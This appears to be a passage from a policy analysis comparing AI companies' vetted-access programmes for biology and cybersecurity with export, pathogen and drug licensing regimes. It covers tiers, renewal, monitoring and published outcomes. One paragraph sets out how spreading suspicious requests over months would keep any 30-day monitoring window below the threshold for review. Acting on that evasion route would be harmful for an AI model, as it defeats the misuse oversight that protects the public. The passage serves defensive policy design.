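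The programme reportedly has a standard grant, which covers a whole team and comes up for renewal every year, and a high-risk grant, which covers one project and comes up for renewal every six months. Both reportedly tie access to a declared purpose, and Anthropic uses offline monitoring to check for other uses, keeping usage data for 30 days. None of these terms appear in the launch announcement, so this account of them is provisional. Secondary reporting is also inconsistent about which models the high-risk grant covers, and the announcement does not settle this because it lists Mythos 5.1 as available to participants in general, with no mention of separate grants.

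If the reported terms are right, the LSVP combines a blanket licence with project approval, which is roughly the arrangement that is preferable in theory. The influenza laboratory might hold a standard grant for routine vaccine work and two high-risk grants for studies of more dangerous strains. Anthropic would then make five decisions a year about the laboratory, one for the team and two for each high-risk project. If the laboratory used the model 500 times a year, there would be one human decision for every 100 uses.

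The declared purpose may matter more than how often access must be renewed. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic examined 30 days of activity on its models and found about 35 separate research efforts that looked potentially concerning. The company could not be certain whether the people behind them intended harm or were doing legitimate science. One case involved a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. If these users had declared their projects beforehand and an institution had vouched for them, a reviewer could have compared the activity with the declarations. A declaration would not prove good intent, because a dishonest scientist could describe a plausible project and carry it out for another reason.

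The 30-day limit would weaken the monitoring of slow projects. In the earlier example, twenty mildly suspicious requests together raised the odds that a user is malicious from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 30. If the user spreads them evenly over ten months, any 30-day window contains only two, which raise the odds to about 1 in 44,000, too low for a reviewer to investigate. Anthropic could avoid the problem by keeping a running risk score or only the flagged exchanges after 30 days and deleting everything else. Otherwise, a reviewer deciding whether to renew a six-month grant could examine only the last month of use.

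Longer retention also increases the risk of theft, because a host that stores a year of unpublished research and patentable designs is a more attractive target. The best retention period depends on how soon signs of a harmful project would appear. A short period is easier to justify if reviewers check high-risk accounts every few weeks instead of waiting for renewal.

### OpenAI puts responsibility on the institution

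OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks the person applying to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for the organisation. The research purpose must fit the organisation's mission. OpenAI may ask for more documents before approval and at any time afterwards.

Approval covers the activities described in the application. The list of possible uses is wide and includes vaccine and drug development, genomics, public-health work, supervised teaching and the assessment of life-science investments. A laboratory could therefore obtain something close to a general licence by describing its work broadly, or something close to project approval by describing one study. The terms do not specify how detailed the description must be, so it is unclear how much the approval restricts. The customer must report any material change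 to the description, which should stop a laboratory from moving into another field without telling OpenAI, as long as its staff remember what the application said.

The customer does much of the monitoring. An organisation confirms that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders such as periodic access reviews, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse, unauthorised access or breach of the terms. This uses the institution's own knowledge, but it works less well when the head of the laboratory misuses the model. A laboratory head would also have reason to keep quiet about a colleague's misuse, because OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

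The terms also require the customer to cover OpenAI's costs, including legal fees, if someone breaches them using the approved credentials and a third party claims compensation. Government bodies that cannot lawfully make such a promise are exempt. The clause gives a university a financial reason to stop staff from sharing logins. It does little about mass harm, which would cost far more than a laboratory could pay, leaving OpenAI, or more likely the victims, to bear the rest. The clause also would not make the customer pay if an approved user followed every rule and harm still resulted.

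This tier gives access to OpenAI's ordinary models. Organisations that want its strongest biology models must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI describes as meant for frontier research in the life sciences. OpenAI also separates access by capability, but it puts the most capable biology work on a different model, whereas Anthropic changes the safeguards around a single model.

### Three tiers for security work

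Anthropic began by giving a limited group of organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model under Project Glasswing, to look for weaknesses in important software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the project started with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, and added 150 in June, among them power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Anthropic said at the time that it had not released the model generally because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such capabilities.

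The Cyber Verification Program (CVP) ran alongside Glasswing and gave vetted security professionals looser safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic merged the two programs in October 2026 (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). The merged program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos, so moving up a tier changes what the safeguards permit but not which models are available (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

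| Tier | Work it opens | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

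Anthropic requires more evidence for Red Team Access than for Defense Access. An individual who wants Defense Access must show a physical government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access must prove that they already do offensive security work. An established testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without these must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a recent test report, contract or client reference with confidential details removed. This alternative is fairer to new companies because it lets them qualify through their work.

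Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems and must list the tasks they cannot do under Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough by itself, because most operators need only defensive help. Anthropic approves a team, which can then carry out many tests, although the list of blocked tasks makes this tier resemble project approval.

In the programme, Anthropic leaves approval of individual uses to others. In-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. This is sensible because Anthropic doesn't know which tests a system's owner, such as a bank, has agreed to. The weakness is that Anthropic receives only a general assurance when the team applies, so it would need some other way to detect a tester who skips the owner's permission.

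Once an organisation is approved, its administrator can also add users without a new application, though at the two higher tiers they must belong to the team named in the application. If the organisation exceeds its user limit, Anthropic suspends the special access in all its workspaces until the number falls back within the limit. A limit of 25 people makes it easier to establish who did what and gives outsiders fewer accounts to steal.

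Anthropic relies more on applicants' word about their organisation's internal security than about their professional record. It prefers to judge the record from sources it can check independently, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. For security, organisations only attest that they run background checks, control their devices and replace access keys every seven days. Some settings are easier to enforce. The higher tiers require organisations to switch off long-lived keys, and from 15 December Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login.

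The CVP rules set no expiry date, so an approved organisation keeps its access until Anthropic narrows or withdraws it. In this respect the CVP is looser than the reported design of the LSVP. A security firm might change owners or lose its certified testers and still have its access three years later, unless monitoring or a chance review revealed the change.

A refused applicant can try again after seven days, which helps honest applicants who were refused by mistake but also gives malicious ones more chances. If a reviewer wrongly approves 20% of malicious applicants, as in the earlier example, and each attempt is independent, a malicious applicant has a 59% chance of getting in within four attempts. The real figure should be lower, because Anthropic can compare a new application with the old one.

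Approval does not remove every restriction. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still meet refusals and blocks during permitted work. The biology safeguards stay on at every tier, and all users remain barred from denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), mass destruction of data, extortion and physical damage. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) therefore overstates what specialists gain when it describes the programme as a trade of closer surveillance for Claude without its filters.

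The surveillance requirement also has exceptions. Under the earlier CVP, Anthropic told customers whose data it did not normally keep to set up a separate workspace with retention switched on. The October rules let customers that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos use the programme internally without retention. On Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, the programme is for now open only to these customers, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of safety flags that the CVP otherwise requires. These organisations may well be trustworthy and have good reasons for secrecy, but Anthropic would have little or no usage history to examine if one of their employees misused the model.

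OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber. It also has tiers and identity checks, and it uses hardware keys, small physical devices needed to log in, so that a stolen password alone is not enough. Liu, who enrolled when the programme still had its old name, considers Anthropic's programme similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

### Offering the results without the model

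Security firms often want to use a restricted model on behalf of their customers, who have not been vetted. Anthropic decides these cases by how much control the customer would have. In a managed service, the approved firm's staff use Claude and review the finished work before handing it over. In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. A named officer of the applicant firm must sign off on each application, and Anthropic aims to decide it in about a week.

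Anthropic offers restricted capabilities through both paid and free code-scanning services. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest patches for a person to review. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, organisations on its Enterprise plan could already run these scans with Mythos 5. In October the company launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models. The maintainer of a small project gets a list of problems without needing permission to use the model directly.

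This arrangement avoids much of the conflict between throughput and safety, because a user who can only receive a security report has few ways to use the model for anything else. But someone who had stolen a company's source code could still submit it for scanning and learn where to attack. An equivalent in biology is harder to imagine, since a vaccine researcher needs to discuss her own experiments and a fixed report would rarely answer her question.

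### What the companies have published about results

The largest published result comes from Glasswing. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, which summarises a Reuters report, reports that the project found more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. If each discovery had needed one approval, a team handling 100 cases a day would have taken 1,000 working days, or about four years, to approve them all. The project could not have run at anything near this scale if every use had needed advance review.

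Anthropic (2026) concedes in its announcement of the Cyber Mission, a programme of support for defenders, that Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Finding vulnerabilities has become easier than ever, but someone still has to confirm and repair them, and Todd reports that experts see repair as the bottleneck. Finding a vulnerability helps defenders very little if nobody repairs it, and a list of unrepaired vulnerabilities could help an attacker who obtained it.

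Only target waiting times are available. Anthropic says high demand is currently making Red Team reviews take longer than two weeks, but doesn't say how much longer. It gives applicants access to any lower tier they qualify for while they wait. Customers who use Mythos through an outside cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many people or organisations have applied to the LSVP, the CVP or the OpenAI biology programme, or how many they approved, refused or later removed. They also don't appear to have published actual waiting times or the rate of misuse among approved users. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a low number of known abuses is due to careful vetting, honest applicants or poor detection.

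The companies' own descriptions are good evidence of the formal rules, because customers agree to those rules and would notice if the descriptions were false, but they are weak evidence of how reviewers apply the rules. Accounts from users help only a little, since applicants who are accepted have more reason to write about it than those who are turned down. Münch, for example, announces his security company's approval as a mark of credibility in *Mondoo Accepted into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*.

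Even if Anthropic could show, with perfect monitoring, that none of Glasswing's roughly 200 organisations had misused the model, that would rule out only a misuse rate above about 1.5% (at 95% confidence). The choice between blanket and per-use approval depends on far lower rates, perhaps one holder in 1,000 or one in 100,000. Glasswing's members also included some of the best-known companies in the world, so their conduct would be a poor guide to that of the smaller firms and individuals who can now apply.

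## Records of export licensing

Export control is the closest official comparison with AI access, because the same authority issues individual and general licences, often for the same dual-use goods. Governments publish refusal rates and waiting times for export licences, while Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish equivalent figures for AI access. Britain also publishes its findings from inspecting companies that hold blanket licences.

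### Licences for one deal and licences for many

Britain's Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), which combines officials from the trade, foreign and defence ministries, issues several kinds of licence. The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) defines the main ones. A standard individual export licence (SIEL) lets an exporter send named goods to a named recipient, up to a stated quantity. An open individual export licence (OIEL) lets one exporter make many shipments of named goods to named countries, and the exporter need not always name quantities or end users in advance. An open general export licence (OGEL) is public, and any exporter can use it, usually after registering online, if the export meets its terms.

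In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports. An exporter applies for an individual licence for particular items and recipients unless the transaction meets the conditions of a licence exception, a published rule that lets anyone export without applying. Under Validated End-User (VEU) status, BIS vets the recipient, and suppliers can then send listed items to an approved foreign site without separate licences.

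| Licence | What it covers | Wait before first use | Usual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK standard individual (SIEL) | Named goods and quantity, named recipient | Median of 19 working days in 2025 on the new system | Two years |
| UK open individual (OIEL) | Named goods, named countries or recipients | 55% decided within 60 working days in 2025 | Three to five years |
| UK open general (OGEL) | Published list of goods and countries | Usually none after registration | Until revoked |
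| US individual | Named items and recipients | Average of 62 days in 2025 | Four years |
| US licence exception | Any transaction that meets published conditions | None | While the rule stands |
| US Validated End-User | Listed items for an approved site | One vetting | Until revoked |

A standard individual export licence (SIEL) can cover several shipments over two years, so even an individual licence is closer to approval of a project than to per-use authorisation.

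### One shipment by two routes

Suppose a British firm wants to sell a corrosion-resistant chemical reactor to a drug company in Singapore. The reactor is on the control list because someone could also use it to make chemical weapons. Before June 2026 the firm would normally have applied for a SIEL. It would have told the ECJU who would use the reactor and for what purpose, and supplied technical specifications. Officials would have run intelligence checks, confirmed that the reactor was on the list, and asked other departments to assess the sale against eight published criteria, including the risk that the buyer passes the goods on. If an adviser had recommended refusal, the departments would have met to discuss it. A refused exporter can appeal to a senior official who took no part in the decision, though only 4 of the 91 appeals decided in 2025 succeeded.

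In June 2026 the ECJU published a new general licence that covers most dual-use goods and extends such broad coverage to exports to Singapore, South Korea, Chile and Uruguay. Under the UK government's *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026), a firm selling a reactor to a buyer in Singapore registers once and checks for itself that the reactor and the destination qualify. No official reviews the buyer before the reactor is shipped. The firm must mark the shipping documents, enter its licence reference on the customs declaration, and keep records for at least four years after the end of the calendar year of the export.

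The general licence leaves much of the judgement to the exporting firm. It stops applying if the firm knows that the buyer intends a prohibited use, such as chemical weapons, or suspects one and has not made all reasonable enquiries. This works well against a dishonest buyer if the firm is honest and asks good questions, but a dishonest firm can skip the enquiries.

One registration can also serve a large institution. The University of Manchester's *New export licence reference for controlled exports* (2026) tells staff that the university has registered for the new licence and that they should stop using two older reference numbers. An AI company that approved a whole university would similarly depend on the university to make sure its researchers knew the terms.

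The ECJU expects the new licence to save exporters more than 500 individual applications a year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence*. That is about 3% of the SIEL applications the ECJU received in 2025. The saving is modest for a licence that covers most of the dual-use list. Many sales to these countries were already made under older general licences, and the sales that still need a SIEL are presumably the harder ones.

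### Waiting times and outcomes

The latest full-year British figures cover 2025. BIS also gives totals for 2025, but its annual report does not divide them into approvals, refusals and applications returned without action, so the US shares below come from fiscal year 2023.

| | UK SIELs, 2025 | UK OIELs, 2025 | US individual licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 14,849 applications received | 444 applications received | About 30,500 processed in 2025 |
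| Approved | 69% | 62% | 85% (2023) |
| Refused or rejected | 3% | 11% | 2% (2023) |
| Returned, withdrawn, stopped or not needed | 27% | 27% | About 13% (2023) |
| Time limit | 70% in 20 working days, 99% in 60 | 60% in 60 working days | 90 days |
| Result in 2025 | 53% and 91% on the new system | 55% on the old system | Average of 62 days |

The American approval rate comes from a Bloomberg report that Transport Topics republished as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The 2% refusal rate comes from JCtrans' *U.S. Export Licensing Backlog Delays AI Chip and High-Tech Equipment Shipments*, a repost of a news story. The remaining 13% are probably mostly applications that BIS returned without action, for instance because they were incomplete or needed no licence.

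Reviewers in both countries refuse very few applications, and many of the others didn't need review. In Britain, 2,865 SIEL applications, nearly one in five, turned out to need no licence. An AI company could also expect unnecessary applications from scientists who aren't sure whether the rules cover their work and apply to be safe, and each would take up a reviewer's time.

Applications for open individual export licences (OIELs) are rejected at a higher rate than those for standard individual export licences (SIELs), but this does not mean that OIEL applicants are more dangerous. The Export Control Joint Unit rejects an OIEL application when it thinks the exports need closer scrutiny, and advises the exporter to apply for SIELs instead. Officials can therefore reject OIEL applications more readily, because a rejection inconveniences an honest exporter but does not prevent the sale. Similarly,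 a laboratory that failed to qualify for a blanket AI licence could apply for each project separately.

The most common reason by far for refusing individual licences was the risk of diversion to an undesirable user or use, which officials cited 437 times in 508 refusals. They can judge this risk only because the application names a recipient.

The ECJU set its 60-day target for SIELs in 2013 and has met it in only two years since. It blames its poor performance in 2025 mainly on complex cases and the move to a new computer system, not on the number of applications. Its published times also understate the wait, because they leave out days when an application is back with the exporter for more information, and on the new system the clock restarts whenever the exporter amends the application. Performance has since improved. In the first quarter of 2026, according to the Export Control Joint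 Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026), officials closed 66% of SIEL cases on the new system within 20 working days, still short of the 70% target.

Open licences can also take a lot of work to administer when holders keep changing them. The ECJU no longer lets exporters add goods or countries to an existing OIEL because assessing such a change takes at least as long as assessing a new application, according to Strong & Herd's *Notice to Exporters 2026/09*.

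### The American slowdown

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began pausing many licence reviews around 5 February 2025, soon after the change of administration. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025), an industry official with more than two decades in the field said they had never seen licensing officers stop like this. A Bloomberg report found that the pause lasted months, that nearly a fifth of rulemaking and licensing staff left within a year, and that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. An unnamed person familiar with the bureau denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and pointed to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications.

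The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* describes licensing as expeditious, because the 62-day average was well below the 90-day limit and close to the 2024 average of 60 days. A critical July 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to the head of BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), instead compares the 62 days with 38 days in 2023. Both comparisons are accurate, and together they suggest that most of the increase came before the pause.

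But the average covers only applications that BIS has finished. If an office closes nine applications in 30 days each and leaves a tenth untouched for a year, it can still report an average of 30 days. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports applications pending for one to two years. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington research institute CSIS, 56% of respondents said their reviews took more than 180 days on average. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with a grievance had more reason to reply, so the survey cannot show how common such waits are. Still, it makes the official average hard to accept as a description of what exporters face.

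BIS processed about 20% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023. Queueing theory predicts that fewer reviewers and an extra veto at the top would produce long delays in any queue already near capacity. Legislators from both parties responded in April 2026 with a bill that would direct BIS to decide applications within 90 days and order an audit of its reviews, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. For AI access, the American experience suggests that a per-use system depends on its operator continuing to staff it, whereas a blanket licence already in force would have remained valid through the pause.

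### What inspectors find among open-licence holders

ECJU inspectors visit companies that hold open licences, along with some other licence holders, and check whether their exports matched the terms. They made 383 checks in 2025, up from 270 the year before. The UK government publishes the results for 362 of them:

| Result in 2025 | First inspection (78) | Routine inspection (224) | Revisit after a failure (60) |
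|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 33% | 37% | 63% |
| Generally compliant (minor errors) | 22% | 27% | 15% |
| Not fully compliant (repeated minor errors or one serious error) | 21% | 19% | 13% |
| Non-compliant (significant errors) | 24% | 18% | 8% |

Nearly a quarter of companies failed their first inspection. The failures included shipping goods or using destinations the licence did not permit, lacking a required undertaking or defence-ministry approval, and exporting without a valid licence. Inspectors sent 66 warning letters and suspended the licences of two repeat offenders.

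Most of these companies were probably careless or confused, not malicious, but an attacker could exploit the same confusion. A laboratory with a blanket AI licence might accidentally breach its terms just as easily, particularly if the terms were long and nobody had read them since applying.

Companies did much better on revisits. When a company fails an inspection, inspectors aim to return within six to eight months, and in 2025 only 8% of revisited companies failed again. Some of that improvement may not last, because the companies knew that inspectors were coming back. Even so, it is good evidence that auditing after the event can correct ordinary errors, though not that it works against people who hide what they do, since inspectors reading a company's records see only what the company chose to write down.

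The failure rates are probably higher than a random sample of open-licence holders would have shown, because the ECJU concentrated on priority sites and cases suggested by intelligence. It also inspected few new holders. Exporters made about 1,590 new registrations for general licences in 2025, and inspectors carried out 78 first inspections. One company can register for several licences, so the share of new holders inspected may be higher than 78 in 1,590, but many exporters clearly use a general licence for some time before anyone inspects them.

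Exporters report many breaches themselves. The tax and customs authority received 267 voluntary disclosures in 2025 and sent 212 warning letters in response, many more than the inspectors sent. An AI company could encourage laboratories to report their own mistakes by being more lenient with those that do than with those that wait for the company to find them.

### What the state can see

With a SIEL, officials know the recipient, the quantity and the stated use before anything leaves the country. They know much less about exports under a general licence. As late as May 2026, the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) acknowledged in *NTE 2026/13* (2026) that only a few OGELs required exporters to put their licence reference on the customs declaration. Customs officers could see that a reactor had left for Singapore, but often had no record linking it to a licence. The ECJU is now adding this requirement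 to all relevant OGELs. Some OGEL holders must also file annual returns on their use of the licence, and in January 2026 the ECJU updated the list of licences that require them.

The customs requirement covers only physical goods. If the firm emails the reactor's design to Singapore, the only record may be the firm's own files, which inspectors see only if they visit. An AI model's answers are more like the emailed design than the reactor, but a host's logs are a much better record than an exporter's files.

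More paperwork does not guarantee accurate data. The stated value of goods on SIELs fell from £143.0 billion in 2024 to £13.9 billion in 2025, although the number of licences fell only slightly. Exporters declare these values themselves, and the ECJU says some ask for far more than they expect to ship so that they won't exceed the limit. Laboratories asked to estimate their use of an AI model would have the same reason to exaggerate, and a limit set too high would give the host little warning of unusual activity.

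American officials have similar gaps in their information, even about individual licences. In 2025 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the agencies reviewing applications alongside BIS lacked easy access to all the relevant information, and that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. Congress sees little of this information. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025) describes a new law that requires BIS to report individual applications to two committees, but only if the recipient is both in an arms-embargoed country, such as China, and on certain US restriction lists.

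The Commerce Department's inspector general examined 76 of 17,801 licences for exports to China and found none that BIS had approved wrongly, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. If auditors chose the 76 at random, the true error rate could be as high as about 3.9% (at 95% confidence), or roughly 690 licences. The audit did not test whether the goods stayed with the approved buyers.

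BIS sends officials to carry out end-use checks in person. In fiscal year 2025 they completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 1,786 after shipment and only 54 before BIS decided on a licence. BIS reports the number of checks but not their results. The State Department, which licenses defence exports separately, gives more detail about its own checks. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* lists 55 unfavourable findings because someone refused to cooperate, 20 because officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and 9 because they could not confirm that the foreign party existed. Checking identity before approval should have caught many of those nine cases.

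British exporters can also ask the government whether it has concerns about a customer, which is close to a KYC check. In 2025 the ECJU answered 9,827 of these enquiries and sent 1,085 letters of concern. A similar service for AI companies would let them draw on government intelligence without waiting for officials to approve every customer. Under a separate scheme, Britain vets many foreign students and researchers before they begin work on sensitive subjects at its universities. In 2025 it approved 28,370 applications and denied 1,343. That is nearly twice the number of SIEL applications, which suggests that a government can vet many scientists when it decides once per course or research post rather than once per experiment.

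### Chip plants in China lose an open-ended approval

In September 2025 BIS announced that it would revoke the VEU status of foreign-owned chip plants in China. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan had used this status to bring in American manufacturing tools without separate licences. The change took effect at the end of the year, which gave the plants about four months to adjust.

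BIS called the old arrangement a loophole that let chipmaking equipment and supplies reach these plants without a licence. In its annual report, BIS does not accuse the plants of passing on equipment or breaking their terms. It wanted control over what the plants could do next, and says it now controls their capacity and level of technology. In the notice of revocation, BIS said it intended to license what the existing plants needed to keep running, but not their expansion or upgrades.

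The same notice predicted about 1,000 additional licence applications a year, which would have added around 3% to the workload of an already struggling bureau. A chip plant also cannot wait two months for every spare part. Around the turn of the year, the government instead gave the companies yearly approvals for 2026, so their suppliers did not have to apply separately.

A few yearly decisions thus replaced a predicted 1,000 applications. The plants got the supplies they needed, and BIS gained a regular chance to change the terms, which it had lacked under open-ended status. However, the plants must now plan long-term investments around permission that lasts only a year. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, whose approvals have no expiry date, resembles the old arrangement, while the reported yearly grants for life scientists resemble the new one. A laboratory would find yearly renewal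 easier than a chip plant does, as long as the decision arrived before the old approval ran out.

### Export rules for model weights, chips and remote access

For a few months in 2025, US export law also covered AI models. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which BIS published that January, required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and let companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries move weights to most destinations without applying for a licence. It also limited how many advanced chips most other countries could buy.

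Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. It later argued that the rule would have stifled the AI industry and alienated allies. The government drafted a replacement for the chip controls but had withdrawn it by April 2026. BIS's annual report, written in 2026, still described the rescission as a plan. No export control aimed specifically at model weights therefore appears to be in force, though general bans on helping weapons programmes still apply. Because the rule was never enforced, there are no licensing figures to show how a control on weights would have worked.

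Chips still require individual licences for the most sensitive destinations. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for some advanced chips bound for China with case-by-case review, provided exporters met security, testing and production criteria (Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* describes the change). Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth* reported that Nvidia had sold no H200 chips to China months after the White House cleared the sales, and attributed this to processing delays. Licences for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia required matching investment in the United States, so officials had to negotiate each one.

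A foreign company can also rent computing power without receiving a chip, and US export rules have generally not treated such rental as an export. In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers that they may need a licence if they know that a cloud provider will use their chips to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Like the British firm with the reactor, the supplier must act on what it knows or suspects about its customer.

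These rules would have little effect on whether a virologist may ask a hosted model about influenza, because the weights stay on the host's server and the chips stay in its data centre. For most such users, access depends mainly on the company's own access programme.

### What the figures leave out

Licensing offices' figures include only the diversion they discover. If a buyer passes a reactor to a weapons programme and nobody notices, the licence is counted as satisfactory, whether it was a SIEL or an OGEL. After media reports about British exports found in Sudan, the ECJU reviewed more than 3,000 old and current licences and saw no evidence that British weapons or ammunition were being used there. Officials could do this because they knew what they had licensed and to whom, whereas under a general licence they would have had to start with the exporters' files.

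The figures also omit cases in which the exporter never applied. Some exporters abandon a sale because they expect a long wait, and others evade the rules by shipping without a licence. British authorities made 172 seizures of strategic goods in 2025 and stopped unlisted goods in another 77 cases because of the risk of military or weapons use, but nobody knows how many similar shipments got through.

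The largest difference is in scale. At 500 uses a year each, only 61 laboratories would generate as many requests as BIS processed in 2025. An export licence usually covers goods that take weeks to make and ship, so a delay of a few weeks may be tolerable. But a scientist in the middle of an analysis may need twenty answers in an hour, each depending on the one before.

Misuse of a general licence can be faster with AI than with exported goods. A company that breaks the terms of an open general export licence (OGEL) must still make, pack and ship each item, and customs officers have a chance to stop the shipment at the border. An approved AI user could obtain thousands of answers long before a yearly inspection. An AI company that issued a similar licence would therefore need to monitor use continuously.

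## Records of pathogen and controlled-drug licensing

Under American rules for dangerous pathogens and controlled drugs, a standing licence covers a laboratory's everyday work, and officials separately approve a few acts that would move the material, change what it can do, or put it to a use with no accepted medical purpose.

| | Dangerous pathogens and toxins | Controlled drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Standing approval | Registration of the laboratory, for up to three years | Registration of the business, doctor or researcher, for one or three years |
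| Checks on staff | FBI records check on each person with access | Mostly left to the employer |
| Separate government approval | Transfers, restricted experiments, changes to the registered work | Research plans for Schedule I drugs, imports and exports of the most tightly controlled drugs |
| Recorded or reported only | Thefts, losses and accidental releases | Domestic orders, distributors' sales, suspicious orders |

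### Registering a laboratory and clearing its staff

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls pathogens and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. Congress first ordered controls on transfers after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail in 1995 and extended them to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001.

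Suppose the influenza laboratory wants to study avian influenza virus, which is on the list. Its application describes its building, the agents it wants, the people who will have access, and the planned work. Officials inspect the site before issuing a certificate. Under the regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules, a certificate covers one location, named agents and specific activities. The laboratory must also appoint a Responsible Official, who is responsible for compliance and has every registered space inspected each year.

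The Federal Select Agent Program's latest annual report covers 2024 and came out in September 2025, according to CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. At the end of 2024, the programme had 230 registered institutions. It approved 960 amendments to their registrations that year, and 677 of these, about three per institution, added or modified a research objective. A laboratory needs official approval before it changes its registered work, so the standing licence already includes a good deal of project approval. An AI company that ties a yearly licence to a declared purpose should expect similarly frequent amendments.

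Getting the first certificate can take years. Of the 15 new applications under review in 2024, 12 had been submitted in earlier years, including two in 2019. Officials approved seven. The annual report does not explain the delays. Applicants may have caused some of them, for instance by applying before their laboratories were ready.

Each person with access also needs clearance, and the regulations define access as the ability to get hold of an agent, whether or not the person plans to use it. The FBI conducts a security risk assessment, searching electronic records for facts that disqualify the person by law. Clearance lasts up to three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held it. The programme granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and barred 18 people. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions, and three were unlawful drug users. Four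 people appealed unsuccessfully.

None of the 18 was barred on suspicion of terrorism. The check is cheap enough to cover thousands of people, but it can find only what is already on record, so someone with bad intentions and a clean history would pass. The low refusal rate also leaves out any unsuitable people who never applied because they knew about the check.

For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, the employer must also assess each person's suitability before giving them access and keep monitoring them afterwards. Staff must report worrying incidents involving themselves or their colleagues, and the laboratory needs at least three security barriers. People who work unescorted with smallpox virus need a Top Secret clearance. About half of the registered institutions (119) held Tier 1 agents in 2024. An AI company could ask universities for similar assessments, since colleagues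 may notice changes in someone's behaviour that don't appear in the model's logs.

### Transfers and restricted experiments

A laboratory needs separate approval to send a select agent to another institution, because the inspection and staff checks at one site give no information about the other. The recipient must be registered, but the sender need not be, since a hospital may find an agent in a patient's sample and want to pass it on. The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024, of which institutions cancelled 47 before shipping.

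That is less than one approval per working day for the whole country, so officials have time to consider each case. The nearest AI equivalent is a request to download a model's weights. Such requests would be far rarer than questions to a hosted model, so an owner could review them one by one.

The regulations also bar registered laboratories from doing a few experiments without approval. eCFR's *§ 73.13 Restricted experiments* includes giving a select agent resistance to a drug when it isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control. Other restricted experiments are making DNA that carries the genes for exceptionally lethal toxins and making hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. These experiments can make an agent more dangerous than the one officials assessed at registration, or create a new supply of it. Laboratories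 also may not keep the products of an unapproved experiment.

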